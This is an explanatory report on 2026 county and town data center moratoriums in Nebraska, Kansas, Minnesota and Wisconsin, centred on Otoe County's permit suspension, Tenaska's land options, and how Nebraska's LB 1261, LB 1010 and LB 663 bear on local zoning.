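# County and town data center moratoriums in Nebraska, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin, May 2026

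## What a data center moratorium is and who can impose one

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, processing or granting applications to build data centers. Local governments across the United States adopted dozens of them in 2025 and 2026, as technology companies looked for land to build computing sites for cloud services and artificial intelligence. In May 2026, five local governments in Nebraska, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin either took up a moratorium or postponed a decision on a particular project. Each dispute involved zoning, the local law that sets what an owner may build on a piece of land.

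Nobody has a settled count of these moratoriums. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had identified 54 local data center moratoriums by late July. The legal researcher Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, found at least 222 communities with moratoriums on data centers, solar and wind farms or battery storage by April. More than half were on data centers, which would put their number above 110. The two counts probably differ in what they include and how thorough the search was.

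### How big a data center is

A data center is a facility that houses and runs servers, data storage and network equipment, along with the cooling and backup power they need. Some fit in a closet, while hyperscale data centers are very large ones built for cloud computing or AI. Industry analysts set the threshold for hyperscale at 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and a power draw above 100 megawatts (MW), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A megawatt is one million watts, and 100 MW would supply roughly 80,000 American households. New hyperscale sites draw 100 to 1,000 MW. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at about 10 to 25 MW.

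Floor area is the weakest guide of the three. Ten thousand square feet is less than a quarter of an acre. The average new American data center was almost 200,000 square feet in 2025, about double the 2016 average, according to *Data Center Land Use* (Lakhanpal, 2026).

A rural county has more reason to look at the land around the building. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025), a guide for planners, reports that recent projects average 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, so a 100 MW project would need 50 to 150 acres. Vantage Data Centers' campus under construction in Port Washington, Wisconsin, fits that range, with nearly 902 MW on roughly 672 acres, according to Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand*. Some planned sites will exceed 1,000 MW and 1,000 acres, according to the Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (2026), a playbook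 for local governments. Most of that land has no servers on it. The research group Epoch AI measured the OpenAI Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from satellite images and found that the main buildings covered about a tenth of the site.

Local legal definitions often differ from the industry's. In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium* reported that the Wisconsin county's moratorium applies to data centers with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. The reported definition does not mention power. The Village of Ashwaubenon's *Ordinance O6-1-26* (2026), also from Wisconsin, classifies a data center as hyperscale at 100,000 square feet or 20 MW. Loup County's *Resolution No. 2026-25* (2026), which the Nebraska county posted as an unsigned text, starts at 65 kilowatts, about what fifty homes draw, so it would cover a modest server building far below Ashwaubenon's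 hyperscale thresholds.

### Who zones what

A zoning ordinance consists of a map that divides the community into districts and a text that lists the uses for each district (Roberts 2019, *Conditional Uses and Zoning Ordinance Amendments*). The ordinance is based on the comprehensive plan, the local government's long-range policy for land use. In a county, the elected governing body adopts the zoning rules. It may be called a commission, board of commissioners or board of supervisors, but this report uses "county board" for all of them. An appointed planning commission reviews land-use applications and advises the elected body, and it decides some applications itself.

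A county usually controls zoning only in its unincorporated area, the land outside any city or village. Cities zone the land inside their own limits. Leavenworth County's moratorium, for instance, covered only unincorporated areas (Linenberger, 2026, *Leavenworth County officials reverse course*), so a city within the county could still approve a data center or adopt its own moratorium.

In Wisconsin, a town is a rural division of a county, similar to a township in other Midwestern states. Some towns fall under county zoning and others have their own. When its board took up a moratorium, Dane County (2026) therefore told residents that it would not apply to cities, villages or any town with its own zoning code. The board of Brown County, around Green Bay, declined to consider a moratorium because the county lacks zoning authority, WisPolitics reported. New Denmark, a town in Brown County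 that does its own zoning, drew up a moratorium and published it in its *Notice of Moratorium of Data Centers* (2026).

Zoning also cannot do everything residents tend to ask for. According to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions*, Wisconsin municipalities may regulate land use, the size of buildings and lots, and the distance from neighbors, but not water use, energy use or electricity rates. Madison's zoning code also cannot treat a data center for AI differently from one that stores business files.

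Local governments get all of these powers from the state. In some states they may act unless state law forbids it, which is called home rule. In others they hold only the powers the state has granted, and many states mix the two. Minnesota is one of several states whose statutes expressly allow moratoriums, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Elsewhere, a local government may have to argue that its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare includes the power to declare one. Courts in some states accept that argument, but Pennsylvania's supreme court has rejected it.

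### The same building under two zoning codes

A moratorium's effect depends on what the zoning text would otherwise allow. For a permitted use, which the district already allows, the developer submits a site plan (a detailed drawing and description of the project). Officials must approve the plan if it meets written standards, as UW–Madison Extension's *Permitted and Prohibited Uses* explains for Wisconsin. A use that the district allows only after case-by-case review needs a conditional use permit, which Kansas counties call a special use permit. If the district does not allow the use at all, the developer can ask for a rezoning, which moves the land into a different district.

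Suppose a company wants to build a one-story, 200,000-square-foot data center on 40 acres of industrial land. The building would look like a warehouse from the road, but its servers would draw 30 MW.

In North County, an invented place, the zoning code lists data processing and warehousing as permitted uses in the industrial district. The zoning administrator checks the site plan's height, setbacks, parking and drainage, finds that they meet the code and issues the permit. The code requires no public hearing. Two hundred letters about electricity would not change the outcome, because the code has no standard for it.

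In South County, which is also invented, the same building on the same kind of land needs a conditional use permit. The county notifies the neighbors and holds a hearing, the planning commission makes a recommendation, and the county board votes. The board can attach conditions, such as a noise limit at the property line. It can also refuse the permit if the project fails a standard in the ordinance, such as compatibility with nearby homes. General dislike of data centers would be a weak ground for refusal, because the board has to judge the application by the ordinance's standards.

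The North County example is plausible. Nichols writes that many zoning codes never mention data centers, so planners classify them as warehousing or light industry, and a campus that draws 100 MW can then get its permit the way a warehouse does. Residents may not hear of it until construction starts. But Nichols does not want every project to go through South County's procedure, because case-by-case permits add time and uncertainty and can repeat reviews that utilities already carry out. Nichols favors measurable standards in the code itself, such as a limit on noise at the property line. A county without such standards needs time to write them, and it may receive an application before it finishes.

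### What a moratorium stops and what it leaves alone

Bommarito defines a development moratorium as a temporary restriction that accompanies an active planning process and responds to identified land-use concerns. A restriction without an end date or any planning is a ban or an open-ended delay, even if officials call it a moratorium. For North County, a moratorium would be the only quick way to stop a project that the code obliges it to approve. South County could already reject the project, so it would mainly gain the chance to improve its standards before using them.

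Loup County's text covers nearly every approval a developer might need, from rezonings and conditional use permits to site plans and building permits, and it bars the county from even accepting an application. In Kansas, Kingman County's *Resolution No. 2026-R9* (2026) is narrower and suspends special use permits and other zoning changes for data centers. Refusing to accept applications can be important where state law sets a deadline for deciding them, also called a shot clock, because under some of these laws a missed deadline counts as approval.

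Applications already on file usually go ahead under the old rules. Loup County exempts those it had accepted as complete before the moratorium took effect, and Kingman County suspends only those that arrive afterward. Madison treated pending applications the same way, according to the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*. But Montgomery County, Maryland, applied its 18-month pause to every large project that had not yet received a building permit, S&P Global reported. Many moratoriums don't address pending applications. Of the 348 moratoriums of all kinds that Bommarito analyzed in detail, 77 percent contain no exemptions, so a developer with a pending application has to argue from state law.

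A moratorium on permits also does not stop a developer from negotiating with landowners, signing contracts or buying land options, which are paid rights to purchase a parcel at an agreed price within an agreed time. The developer can therefore be better prepared when the pause ends than when it began. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, two energy companies were acquiring land around the time the county adopted a pause in January 2026, according to the inventory *Kansas Moratoria* (2026), which found no filed application.

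Local governments usually impose a moratorium to give themselves time to write rules. Madison's zoning code had no definition of a data center, and the city warned that if the pause expired without new rules, almost any type of data center could be built in its business areas with very few controls. Loup County also cites the need to avoid a rush of applications under the old rules before the new ones are ready. Columbia Law School lists the common requirements under state law: a finding that the government needs the pause for study or rule-writing, a definite end (often a year at most), a scope that does not discriminate, and a valid public purpose.

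Landowners can also object that a pause takes their property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 case about building near Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court declined to treat temporary moratoriums as automatic takings and left courts to weigh each on its facts. The two moratoriums in that case, which together lasted about 32 months, survived the challenge. But the court suggested that any lasting more than a year deserve special skepticism, Bommarito notes, and the median in the paper's data is 365 days. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and can send investment to places with more predictable rules.

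### Earlier pauses nearby

Eight Kansas counties had moratoriums in force by April 2026, according to *Kansas Moratoria*. One was Harvey County, whose board voted unanimously on January 13 to halt data center applications on unincorporated land through the end of 2028. Hutch Post's *Harvey County Commission places moratorium on data center developments* (2026) reported that nobody had applied to build one there.

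Madison, Wisconsin, approved its moratorium the same day. It covers new data centers of more than 10,000 square feet where the data center is the main use of the property, and it expires on January 24, 2027. The replacement rules that went to the city council in November 2026 would ban hyperscale data centers.

Eagan, Minnesota, a suburb of Saint Paul, adopted a one-year moratorium on February 17. Reports differ on which projects it covers. According to Colvin's *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments*, it covers projects that would use more than 20 MW and be within 500 feet of homes. FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved* reports that it covers projects meeting either condition, which would make it much broader. By July, the city was promising to defend the moratorium through the legal process, according to MPR News' *Data centers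 in Minnesota* (2026).

Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, followed on April 28 with an 18-month moratorium for the areas it zones. *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026), an inventory, lists petitions from three towns and a developer's approaches to landowners, but no application. Isthmus reported that the vote surprised Dane County officials and led the county board's chair to ask its lawyers again about a moratorium.

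### The decisions of May 2026

- **May 12:** Edgerton, Kansas, tabled a data center project, meaning that it put off the decision.
- **May 13:** Leavenworth County, Kansas, adopted a 90-day moratorium.
- **May 15:** Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced a resolution for an 18-month moratorium.
- **May 19:** Otoe County, Nebraska, suspended data center permits for up to a year.
- **May 19:** Wright County, Minnesota, adopted an emergency moratorium.
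- **June 4:** The Dane County board approved its 18-month pause, by then limited to hyperscale data centers, according to the board's release in WisBusiness' *Dane County Board* (2026).

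## Otoe County, Nebraska: permits suspended for up to a year

Otoe County is in southeast Nebraska, south of Omaha and east of Lincoln. On May 19, 2026, its board voted to suspend, for up to a year, the permits a new data center would need. Some residents had called for a pause after news reports that Google was considering an exceptionally large data center somewhere in the state. Meanwhile, Tenaska, an Omaha energy developer and Google's possible partner, was signing land deals in the county.

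### The Google proposal and Tenaska's land options

Flatwater Free Press, a nonprofit newsroom, made the plan public in March in *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln*. It had obtained documents that circulated in January at a private meeting of a public power district, a publicly owned electric utility. The documents described a Google data center that would draw 1,000 to 3,000 MW and a private natural gas plant to supply it. Tenaska would be responsible for the power, and equipment at the plant would capture carbon dioxide. The project could start operating as soon as 2029. The documents did not name a site.

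Lincoln's electric utility needs about 800 MW at its summer peak. The low end of Google's range, 1,000 MW, is a quarter more than that and ten times the industry's hyperscale threshold. The high end is almost four times Lincoln's peak. The gas plant could produce more than twice as much power as Gerald Gentleman Station, Nebraska's largest power plant at 1,365 MW.

It is hard to judge how firm the plan was. Google and Tenaska did not answer the newsroom's questions. The documents listed the pipeline company Tallgrass Energy as a possible gas supplier, but Tallgrass said it had no partnership for a new data center or a Tenaska plant in Nebraska. Google already has Nebraska data centers in Papillion, Omaha and Lincoln, so a fourth location would not be surprising.

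The land deals are easier to trace because they appear in county deed records. Tenaska had been buying land options through two companies since December 2025. Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers*, which covers the Otoe County vote, updated the newsroom's count.

| County | Acres under option, March 11, 2026 | Acres under option, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | at least 1,000 | at least 1,509 |
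| Otoe | nearly 300 | at least 1,454 |
| Cass | at least 860 | at least 1,123 |
| Lancaster | at least 450 | nearly 680 |

Otoe County had the least optioned land of the four in March and the second most by May. It accounted for more than half of the growth.

Landowners and officials heard different accounts of what the land was for. Rick Wheatley, who owns about 80 acres in Otoe County, said a Tenaska representative first described a power plant that could serve an AI center, on 2,000 acres near a gas pipeline, but then described a business park instead. Wheatley wondered who would build one "in the middle of nowhere" and turned the company down. Emily Haxby, a board member in neighboring Gage County, said Tenaska had told her and two colleagues about a gas plant for an industrial park that might hold factories, a data center or both. She understood that the company wanted roughly 1,000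 to 3,000 acres.

By May, Tenaska had options on about 4,770 acres across the four counties. That is more than either account described for a single project, so the company may have been keeping several sites available. Neither the options nor the January documents show that Google had chosen Otoe County.

### What the county decided

The county's planning commission had recommended a moratorium by mid-April. *Nebraska Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that runs to April 29, attributes the recommendation to a large public response and to concerns about health, the environment and whether a data center would suit the community. The inventory found no formal application for a project. It notes that the county's 2025 zoning draft defines a data center, but it could not establish how the draft would treat one in each district, including whether it would be a permitted use or need a conditional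 use permit.

Commissioner Chuck Cole said the May 19 decision suspended the permits for up to a year. County officials would use the time to study data centers and update their regulations. Grist, the environmental news outlet that worked with the Nebraska newsroom on the story, reported that officials also wanted to examine how data centers fit the county's future plans. Swanson (2026) reported in *Otoe County passes moratorium, data center or not* that the county had formed a committee to review its comprehensive plan. Changing that plan could give the board firmer grounds for new limits on where data centers may go.

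Neither news organization published a vote count or an exact end date. A full year would run to May 19, 2027, but "up to" suggests that the board could end the suspension earlier if its new rules are ready. The coverage also doesn't specify whether the county will stop accepting applications or only withhold permits. This could matter because a new state law, LB 663, sets deadlines for county decisions on such applications.

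### The case for the pause and the worry about business

Wynee Benedict of Nebraska City, the county seat, asked the board whether the county had enough water for a data center and who would pay for its power. She also asked whether the buildings would create a heat island, an area noticeably warmer than its surroundings. She referred to the reporting on Google's proposal.

After the vote, Benedict said the county needed rules in place before a data center arrived so that it would not have to "play catch up." That argument holds even if her fears about water or heat are exaggerated, because new rules usually do not cover applications already filed.

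Jim Nemec, another resident, was more doubtful. He told the board that the county had said no to many things, almost by reflex, and should perhaps say yes to a few. He accepted that officials might need a temporary ban to study the subject, but worried that outsiders would think Otoe County was closed to business.

Tenaska made the same argument a month later in Gage County, where about 1,500 acres were under option. Nebraska Public Media's *Data centers are eyeing Nebraska. Here's how counties are responding* (2026) describes a four-hour planning commission meeting on June 16 in a courtroom so full that people stood along the walls. Eli Waring, an associate developer at Tenaska and the only person to speak against a moratorium, said other counties had avoided even short ones because of the signal they could send to business. The commission unanimously recommended an 18-month moratorium.

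There is little evidence yet on whether Waring is right. The land Tenaska has under option in Otoe County grew almost fivefold between March and May. The planning commission backed a moratorium during that period, so the prospect of one evidently did not drive the company away. But an option costs far less than a building, and a developer can hold one through a pause. The delay would be a bigger problem for the schedule in the January documents. Tenaska's chief executive, Chris Leitner, told state lawmakers that the company had reserved more than $2 billion of generating equipment that could be available in late 2028. If Google still wanted to open in 2029, losing a year could be a good reason to choose another county. Some counties would welcome the business. The zoning administrator of Holt County, in northeast Nebraska, told Nebraska Public Media that he was open to anything that would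 help the county develop.

Jon Cannon, who directs the Nebraska Association of County Officials, thought developers could avoid some of the hostility by telling residents about large projects as early as possible. He said people react badly when they first hear of a project from a neighbor who has just signed a contract. In Otoe County, Tenaska had been collecting options for about three months before the newsroom reported on them.

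### LB 1261: private power plants for very large customers

While Tenaska was signing options, the governor's office was promoting a bill that would make projects like Tenaska's easier to build. Nebraskans get their electricity from public power districts, cities and cooperatives. State law lets the public power districts use eminent domain to take a private power plant and compensate its owner. Private wind and solar farms were already protected from this. According to the Omaha Public Power District, companies could build private gas plants but could not connect them to the grid.

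The threat of a takeover makes a power plant harder for a developer to finance. Delette Marengo of Tenaska put the cost of a plant at up to $3 billion in Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska energy law touted by Gov. Pillen, state leaders as development boost* (2026), and lenders would want to know that the borrower will keep the plant. Public utilities had their own reason to support the bill, which was that a customer could get power sooner if its developer already had turbines, transformers and similar equipment. Javier Fernandez of the Omaha Public Power District told a legislative committee that the wait for such equipment had grown from 18 months to five years or more, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Eminent domain carve-out proposed for AI data center power plants*.

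The law bars public utilities from taking over a private plant if the project meets the conditions in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1261* (2026):

1. The plant serves an industrial customer that adds more than 1,000 MW of new demand at a single site.
2. The plant is on the customer's site or next to it, and the two have electrically equivalent connections to the grid. The Nebraska Power Review Board, a state body, must approve the plant.
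3. The plant's owner and the public utilities involved sign a long-term contract. It must preserve the local utility's exclusive right to sell power to retail customers, give the utilities benefits they find acceptable and forbid the industrial customer to resell electricity. The utilities also waive their right to take the plant for as long as the contract lasts.
4. The industrial customer pays every cost that its project causes for public utilities, including grid upgrades and congestion fees.
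5. The plant serves only that customer, unless the utilities under contract agree otherwise. Such a waiver would allow the owner to sell surplus power to the grid.
6. The parties sign the contract by December 31, 2031.

A Google data center at exactly 1,000 MW, the bottom of the proposed range, would fall just short of the size threshold, and a company could not combine two 600 MW campuses in different places to meet it. The customer does not have to be a data center. The governor's policy director, Kenny Zoeller, mentioned factories and sustainable aviation fuel plants as other possible users.

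Senator Barry DeKay, who introduced the bill for Governor Jim Pillen, said it placed the whole financial burden on the private side. That is a fair description of the electricity costs the law covers, since the developer finances the plant, the customer reimburses the utilities, and ratepayers do not own an idle power station if the project fails. The law does not address the price of natural gas, which many Nebraskans use to heat their homes. Kenneth Gillingham, an energy economist at Yale, told Flatwater Free Press that new gas-fired projects under the bill would probably raise that price.

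Zoeller said the governor's office wrote the law in coordination with Tenaska, the public power utilities and others, but denied that any investment depended on its passage. Tenaska gave $50,000 to Pillen's reelection campaign on December 30, bringing its donations for 2025 to $65,000. State senator Myron Dorn had granted the company an option on about 80 acres in Gage County. Dorn disclosed the possible conflict of interest on the day the floor debate began, after a reporter asked about it, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Nebraska lawmaker among those who optioned land for potential data center project*. He declined to abstain, writing that he had one vote of 49 and that the bill would benefit the entire state.

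### Conrad's objections and DeKay's reply

Senator Danielle Conrad of Lincoln, who led the opposition, argued that the state was hurrying to accommodate one large company at the expense of its public power system, water and ratepayers. DeKay answered that public power "still holds the keys," as quoted in Nebraska Public Media's *Senators advance bill for energy projects in response to Google's proposal* (2026).

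The text of the law supports DeKay on electricity, partly because of two of Conrad's amendments. A project can use the exemption only if the utilities sign the contract. The amendments, which senators adopted without a dissenting vote, require the utilities' governing boards to approve the contract and any waiver that lets the plant serve other customers. Conrad wanted elected board members rather than managers to make those decisions, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Eminent domain carve-out for private power plants clears first round*.

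The law does not address her objection about water. A proposal in the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1261* (2026) would have made the industrial customer report how much water its facility expected to use, where the water would come from and how that might affect nearby farms and homes, all before the Power Review Board ruled on the plant. Supporters of the bill voted down her disclosure requirements, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Legislature advances bill paving the way for data centers* (2026). They also rejected an amendment requiring closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water. A utility's board can still refuse a contract, but the law does not require it to consider the effect on wells.

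Senator John Cavanaugh of Omaha warned that the bill could weaken public power for a single development that might never happen. Senator Mike Moser of Columbus thought the risk of failure was a reason to support the bill, since private investors would bear the losses.

Senators gave the bill first-round approval by 34 votes to 7 on March 18 and passed it by 33 to 16 on April 10. Pillen signed it four days later, and it took effect in mid-July. The law restricts utilities but does not affect county zoning, so Otoe County could still suspend permits. The suspension may also delay a gas plant that relies on the law's exemption, which requires a customer using more than 1,000 MW beside the plant. Few businesses other than data centers use that much power.

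### A duty to report

On the day they passed LB 1261, senators voted 49 to 0 for a bill that will give the public more information about data centers once they are operating. According to Grist's *Nebraska wants data centers to come clean about water usage*, the state had no official count of data centers, and the best figures on their water use came from companies that chose to publish them.

Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) requires the owner or operator of a data center with a peak demand of at least 10 MW to report to the state by September 30 each year. The report must include the facility's owners and developers, address, floor area, annual electricity demand and water use. It must also list tax exemptions, incentive payments, efficiency measures and any commitments to renewable energy. The owner or operator must pay for eventually dismantling the data center and sign a community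 benefit agreement with the places it affects, although the law sets no minimum terms for that agreement.

For Otoe County, the reports could replace some guesswork with figures from Google's existing Nebraska sites, but they will not show what a proposed data center would use. Conrad's failed amendment would have required water estimates in advance, at least for projects covered by LB 1261.

LB 1010 does require a customer that wants more than 20 MW at one site to tell the utility early on whether it is pursuing a similar request that could lead it to change or withdraw the first one. The utility may not share that information, so a county board would not learn from the utility that a developer was also considering a site elsewhere. The customer must also pay the greater of $50,000 or $1,000 per megawatt for the utility's initial study. For a project in Google's size range, the fee would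 be $1 million to $3 million, enough to discourage a speculative request.

### After the vote

In early July, Nebraska Public Media still listed Otoe among the counties with moratoriums in place. Cass County, where Tenaska had also optioned land, approved a 12-month pause in August (Ronen, 2026, *Cass County joins data center moratorium push*).

There appears to be no later public record of new data center rules in Otoe County, an early end to the suspension or an application to build. The suspension was therefore probably still in force in early December 2026, with about five months left if it runs the full year. Neither Google nor Tenaska is known to have announced a site in the county, and the status of their proposal is unclear. If the suspension lasts until May 2027, a developer would still have more than four and a half years to sign a contract under LB 1261.

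## Nebraska's permit deadline law and the moratoriums that followed

Two months after Otoe County's vote, a new state law, LB 663, began limiting how long a Nebraska county can take to decide on a conditional use permit. If the county board misses its deadline, the applicant gets the permit automatically. Legislators wrote the law with livestock farms in mind, but it also covers data centers. In May, Jon Cannon of the Nebraska Association of County Officials predicted that the law would lead a number of counties to adopt moratoriums. At least 14 had done so by mid-September.

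### A livestock bill with a wider reach

Senator Tanya Storer of Whitman introduced LB 663 in January 2025 to help farmers who need county permission to build or expand livestock operations. The Platte Institute, a think tank that campaigned for the bill, says in *LB 663* that counties handled similar applications inconsistently and often slowly, which discouraged investment. Senator Fred Meyer of St. Paul said he had seen boards "drag their feet" on feedlots because of popular opposition, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Conditional use permit measure clears first round*. Meyer argued that feedlot requirements were already well defined, so an operation that met them deserved a quick answer.

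Senator John Cavanaugh of Omaha objected to putting artificial time limits on government decisions. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB663* (2025), the county officials' association also opposed the bill at its 2025 hearing, and one lobbyist supported it on behalf of nine farm and biofuel groups. The association dropped its opposition after Storer added what she called a "fire exit," which lets a board restart the time limit when important new information turns up.

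Senators passed the bill 43–5 on February 20, 2026, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Conditional use permit measure clears final round*. Governor Jim Pillen signed it four days later. The Legislature's *Cross Reference Table* (2026) lists July 18 as its effective date.

The Nebraska Governor's Office's announcement, *Gov. Pillen Signs Legislation Improving County Zoning Processes for Ag Producers*, did not mention data centers. But the law amends the general statute on county conditional use permits. *Nebraska Legislature Streamlines County Conditional Use Permitting* (2026), a notice from Baird Holm, an Omaha law firm that represents developers, argued that the new provisions therefore apply to every kind of project. Some older parts of the statute expressly cover only livestock, so the Legislature could have limited the new provisions the same way. Senators also discussed wind farms,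 solar farms and battery storage during debate.

The firm's clients benefit from that reading, but the other side seems to accept it. Baird Holm's *Nebraska Statute Streamlining County Conditional Use Permits Takes Effect* (2026) reported in August that the county officials' association had publicly confirmed it. The sentence requiring officials to decide solely on zoning regulations could still cause an argument, because it is in a paragraph that begins with livestock, while the deadlines are in a separate subsection that covers all conditional uses.

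### The clock, step by step

Suppose a developer files a complete data center application on Monday, August 3, 2026. The planning commission advises the county board, which makes the decision, and both take all the time that Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 663* (2026) allows.

| Step | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| The zoning administrator or planning commission checks that the application is complete | 30 days | September 2, 2026 |
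| The planning commission recommends approval or denial | 90 days | December 1, 2026 |
| The county board makes its own completeness check | 30 days | December 31, 2026 |
| The county board grants or denies the permit | 90 days | March 31, 2027 |

The whole process takes 240 days. If the board has not voted by March 31, the law treats the permit as granted.

A developer could argue for an earlier deadline, because each 90-day period starts when officials receive a complete application, not necessarily when they finish checking it. If the application was complete on arrival, the two checks might have to fit inside the two 90-day periods. The board would then have 180 days in total and would have to vote by January 30. A cautious county would plan to vote by then.

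An incomplete application takes longer. Officials have 10 days after finding it incomplete to tell the applicant in writing what is missing, and another 30 days to check the new material once it arrives. The board can ask for more information during its own review, even if the planning commission was satisfied.

Automatic approval applies only when the board misses its final deadline. The law sets no penalty for a planning commission that misses its 90 days, even in counties where the commission grants or denies permits. But the governor's announcement described approval as automatic whenever officials fail to act in time.

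### Restarting the board's clock

The law's exception applies when the board learns something that "materially affects" the application. The law defines this as information that bears heavily on a question of state law, on whether the project meets the county's zoning rules, or on the rights of anyone affected. The last category could be broad, since it might include the rights of neighbors with wells.

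In the example, suppose the board receives a survey on March 1, 2027, showing that the cooling equipment would be closer to a house than the zoning code allows. The board can vote at an open meeting to require a new application. If the developer files it on April 1, the board's new deadline is June 30, 90 days later. Or the board can ask for specific information at a hearing at least 90 days after its vote. If it holds that hearing on June 1, its new deadline is August 30, a little over a year after the developer first applied.

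The provision seems to contain a drafting mistake. It lets the board act before the end of the 90-day period in subdivision (7)(b), but that period is the planning commission's, and the board's own 90 days are in (7)(c). Read literally, if the commission used its full 90 days, the board would have no time left to use the provision. The Legislature's summaries describe the provision as running until the board's deadline, and a court might well follow that purpose, but a county that relied on a restart would still be taking some risk.

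### What officials may consider

LB 663 also requires officials to decide applications solely on county zoning regulations, and they cannot make approval depend on the applicant first getting a permit from another agency. They must presume that the applicant will comply with local, state and federal requirements, and anyone who disputes this has the burden of proof. Officials must approve the application unless there is factual evidence against it, and they must issue written findings of fact either way.

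A county might allow industrial projects by conditional use permit, with a 500-foot setback from homes but no limits on noise or groundwater use. If a developer proposed a data center 600 feet from the nearest house, forty neighbors might testify that the cooling fans would keep them awake and that the water in their wells could drop. Even if they were right, the board would have trouble refusing the permit because the project would meet every standard in the code.

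If the code limited noise to 50 decibels at the property line, a study predicting 58 would give the board a reason to deny the permit. The denial would be hard to overturn because anyone who appeals, including a developer, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the decision was arbitrary, capricious or illegal, or that it did not follow the county's zoning regulations. In most civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than not. LB 663 therefore protects a county with good written standards far more than a county with none.

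Meyer's argument applies less well to data centers. A quick decision is fair to everyone when the rules are clear, but many counties hadn't written any for data centers. Cannon told Flatwater Free Press that counties would want to put their regulations in order and might adopt moratoriums "on a lot of things, not just data centers."

A county can write rules quickly. Hitchcock County, in southwest Nebraska, rejected a data mining project in January 2025 and adopted a moratorium on February 3. It held a hearing on new zoning rules on March 17, according to *Nebraska Moratoria*. The rules allowed data centers and cryptocurrency mining by conditional use permit in some districts, and the county approved a data center in October. Lincoln County's review of its wind and solar rules took three years, partly because the county was waiting for a new comprehensive plan. A developer who applied during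 a review that long could get a permit well before the county finished its rules.

### Does a moratorium stop the clock?

LB 663 does not mention moratoriums, and no court ruling or official opinion appears to have addressed whether a moratorium stops the permit deadline from running. The answer may depend on how far along an application is when the moratorium begins.

The first 30-day period under LB 663 begins when the planning commission receives an application. A county that refuses to accept applications, as Loup County's text requires, could therefore argue that the period never begins. A developer could reply that the commission receives an application when it arrives at the commission's office, and that a county resolution cannot cancel a deadline in state law. Even if the developer is right, the application would not yet be approved automatically, because the board's period begins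 only after the commission makes its recommendation, and a commission observing a moratorium would not make one. The developer would probably have to ask a court to order the commission to act.

A moratorium is riskier for a county if an application has already reached the board. If members stop work on it, the permit could be granted by default on the 91st day. They could vote to deny it instead, but they must base a denial on zoning regulations, and a developer might argue that a moratorium isn't a zoning regulation. Loup County avoids this problem by exempting complete applications already on file.

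A moratorium may also be open to challenge because of how the county adopted it. The statute that LB 663 amends bars a county board from acting on zoning until it has the planning commission's recommendation. Otoe, Cass and Gage counties all got that recommendation first. A developer could easily object if a board skipped this step. Loup County's text cites the county's general police powers and a zoning statute from the part of Nebraska law on cities and villages. The second citation may be a harmless error from a borrowed template, but a developer's lawyer could raise it.

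Loup County's moratorium would last 12 months or until new rules take effect, whichever comes first. The board could extend it more than once if it finds that it reasonably needs the time. An applicant who can show undue hardship could ask for an exemption. The exemption might help the county defend the moratorium as reasonable, although repeated extensions would make that harder.

### When zoning does not name data centers

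A county whose zoning code does not mention data centers may be better protected than its officials realize. Under the same statute, a conditional use permit can authorize only a use "specifically identified" in the county's regulations as one that may need special conditions. On a plain reading, such a county cannot grant a data center this permit. The developer would first have to ask the county to change its zoning text, and LB 663 sets no deadline for that decision.

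Counties disagree about this. Clay and Cuming counties told Nebraska Public Media that they would deny any application, while Brown and Johnson counties would allow a data center with a conditional use permit. Some may be relying on a broad category in their codes, such as industrial or commercial uses. Nobody seems to have tested in court whether a broad category is specific enough.

It is also unclear what would happen if a board let the 90 days run out on an application for an unlisted use. LB 663 would treat the permit as granted, even though the county would have no power to grant it under the same statute. The board's safest response would be to deny the application in writing before the deadline. A moratorium would probably help most in counties whose zoning rules name data centers without setting standards for them, or have a category loose enough to include them.

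### The pauses spread

By July 2, Nebraska Public Media had counted 11 counties with moratoriums: Box Butte, Butler, Custer, Dundy, Furnas, Harlan, Hayes, Johnson, Kearney, Otoe and Seward. All of them acted before LB 663 took effect, which is consistent with wanting a pause in place before the law's permit deadline applied.

The timing doesn't prove that the law caused the pauses. Reports of Google's plans and Tenaska's land options had already alarmed people in the southeast. But Box Butte County, in the panhandle, and Dundy County, in the southwest corner, are both hundreds of miles from those land options. Many counties were revising their plans anyway. The broadcaster surveyed all 93 Nebraska counties, and 27 of those that answered had recently updated their plans or zoning rules, were updating them or were about to. Some of the 27 had started for reasons other than data centers.

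Logan County became the twelfth Nebraska county to adopt a temporary ban on July 15, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Twelfth Nebraska county temporarily bans data centers* (2026). Its 12-month moratorium also covers wind farms, solar farms and cryptocurrency mining, much as Cannon had predicted. The county clerk, Jennifer Nicholson, said the county was rewriting its comprehensive plan and zoning regulations, which did not cover data centers. Commissioner Jon Hill rejected Tenaska's argument that a moratorium makes a county look closed to business, saying Logan County had made clear that the pause would last only until its rules were ready.

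Cass County already had draft rules for data centers when its planning commission met before a full event hall on July 13. The rules would confine data centers to industrial districts, of which the county has few, and require closed-loop cooling "where feasible," according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers* (2026). Developers of the largest projects would have to submit a plan showing how their power demand would grow. The commission recommended the rules, but it also recommended a moratorium because members wanted more time for research.

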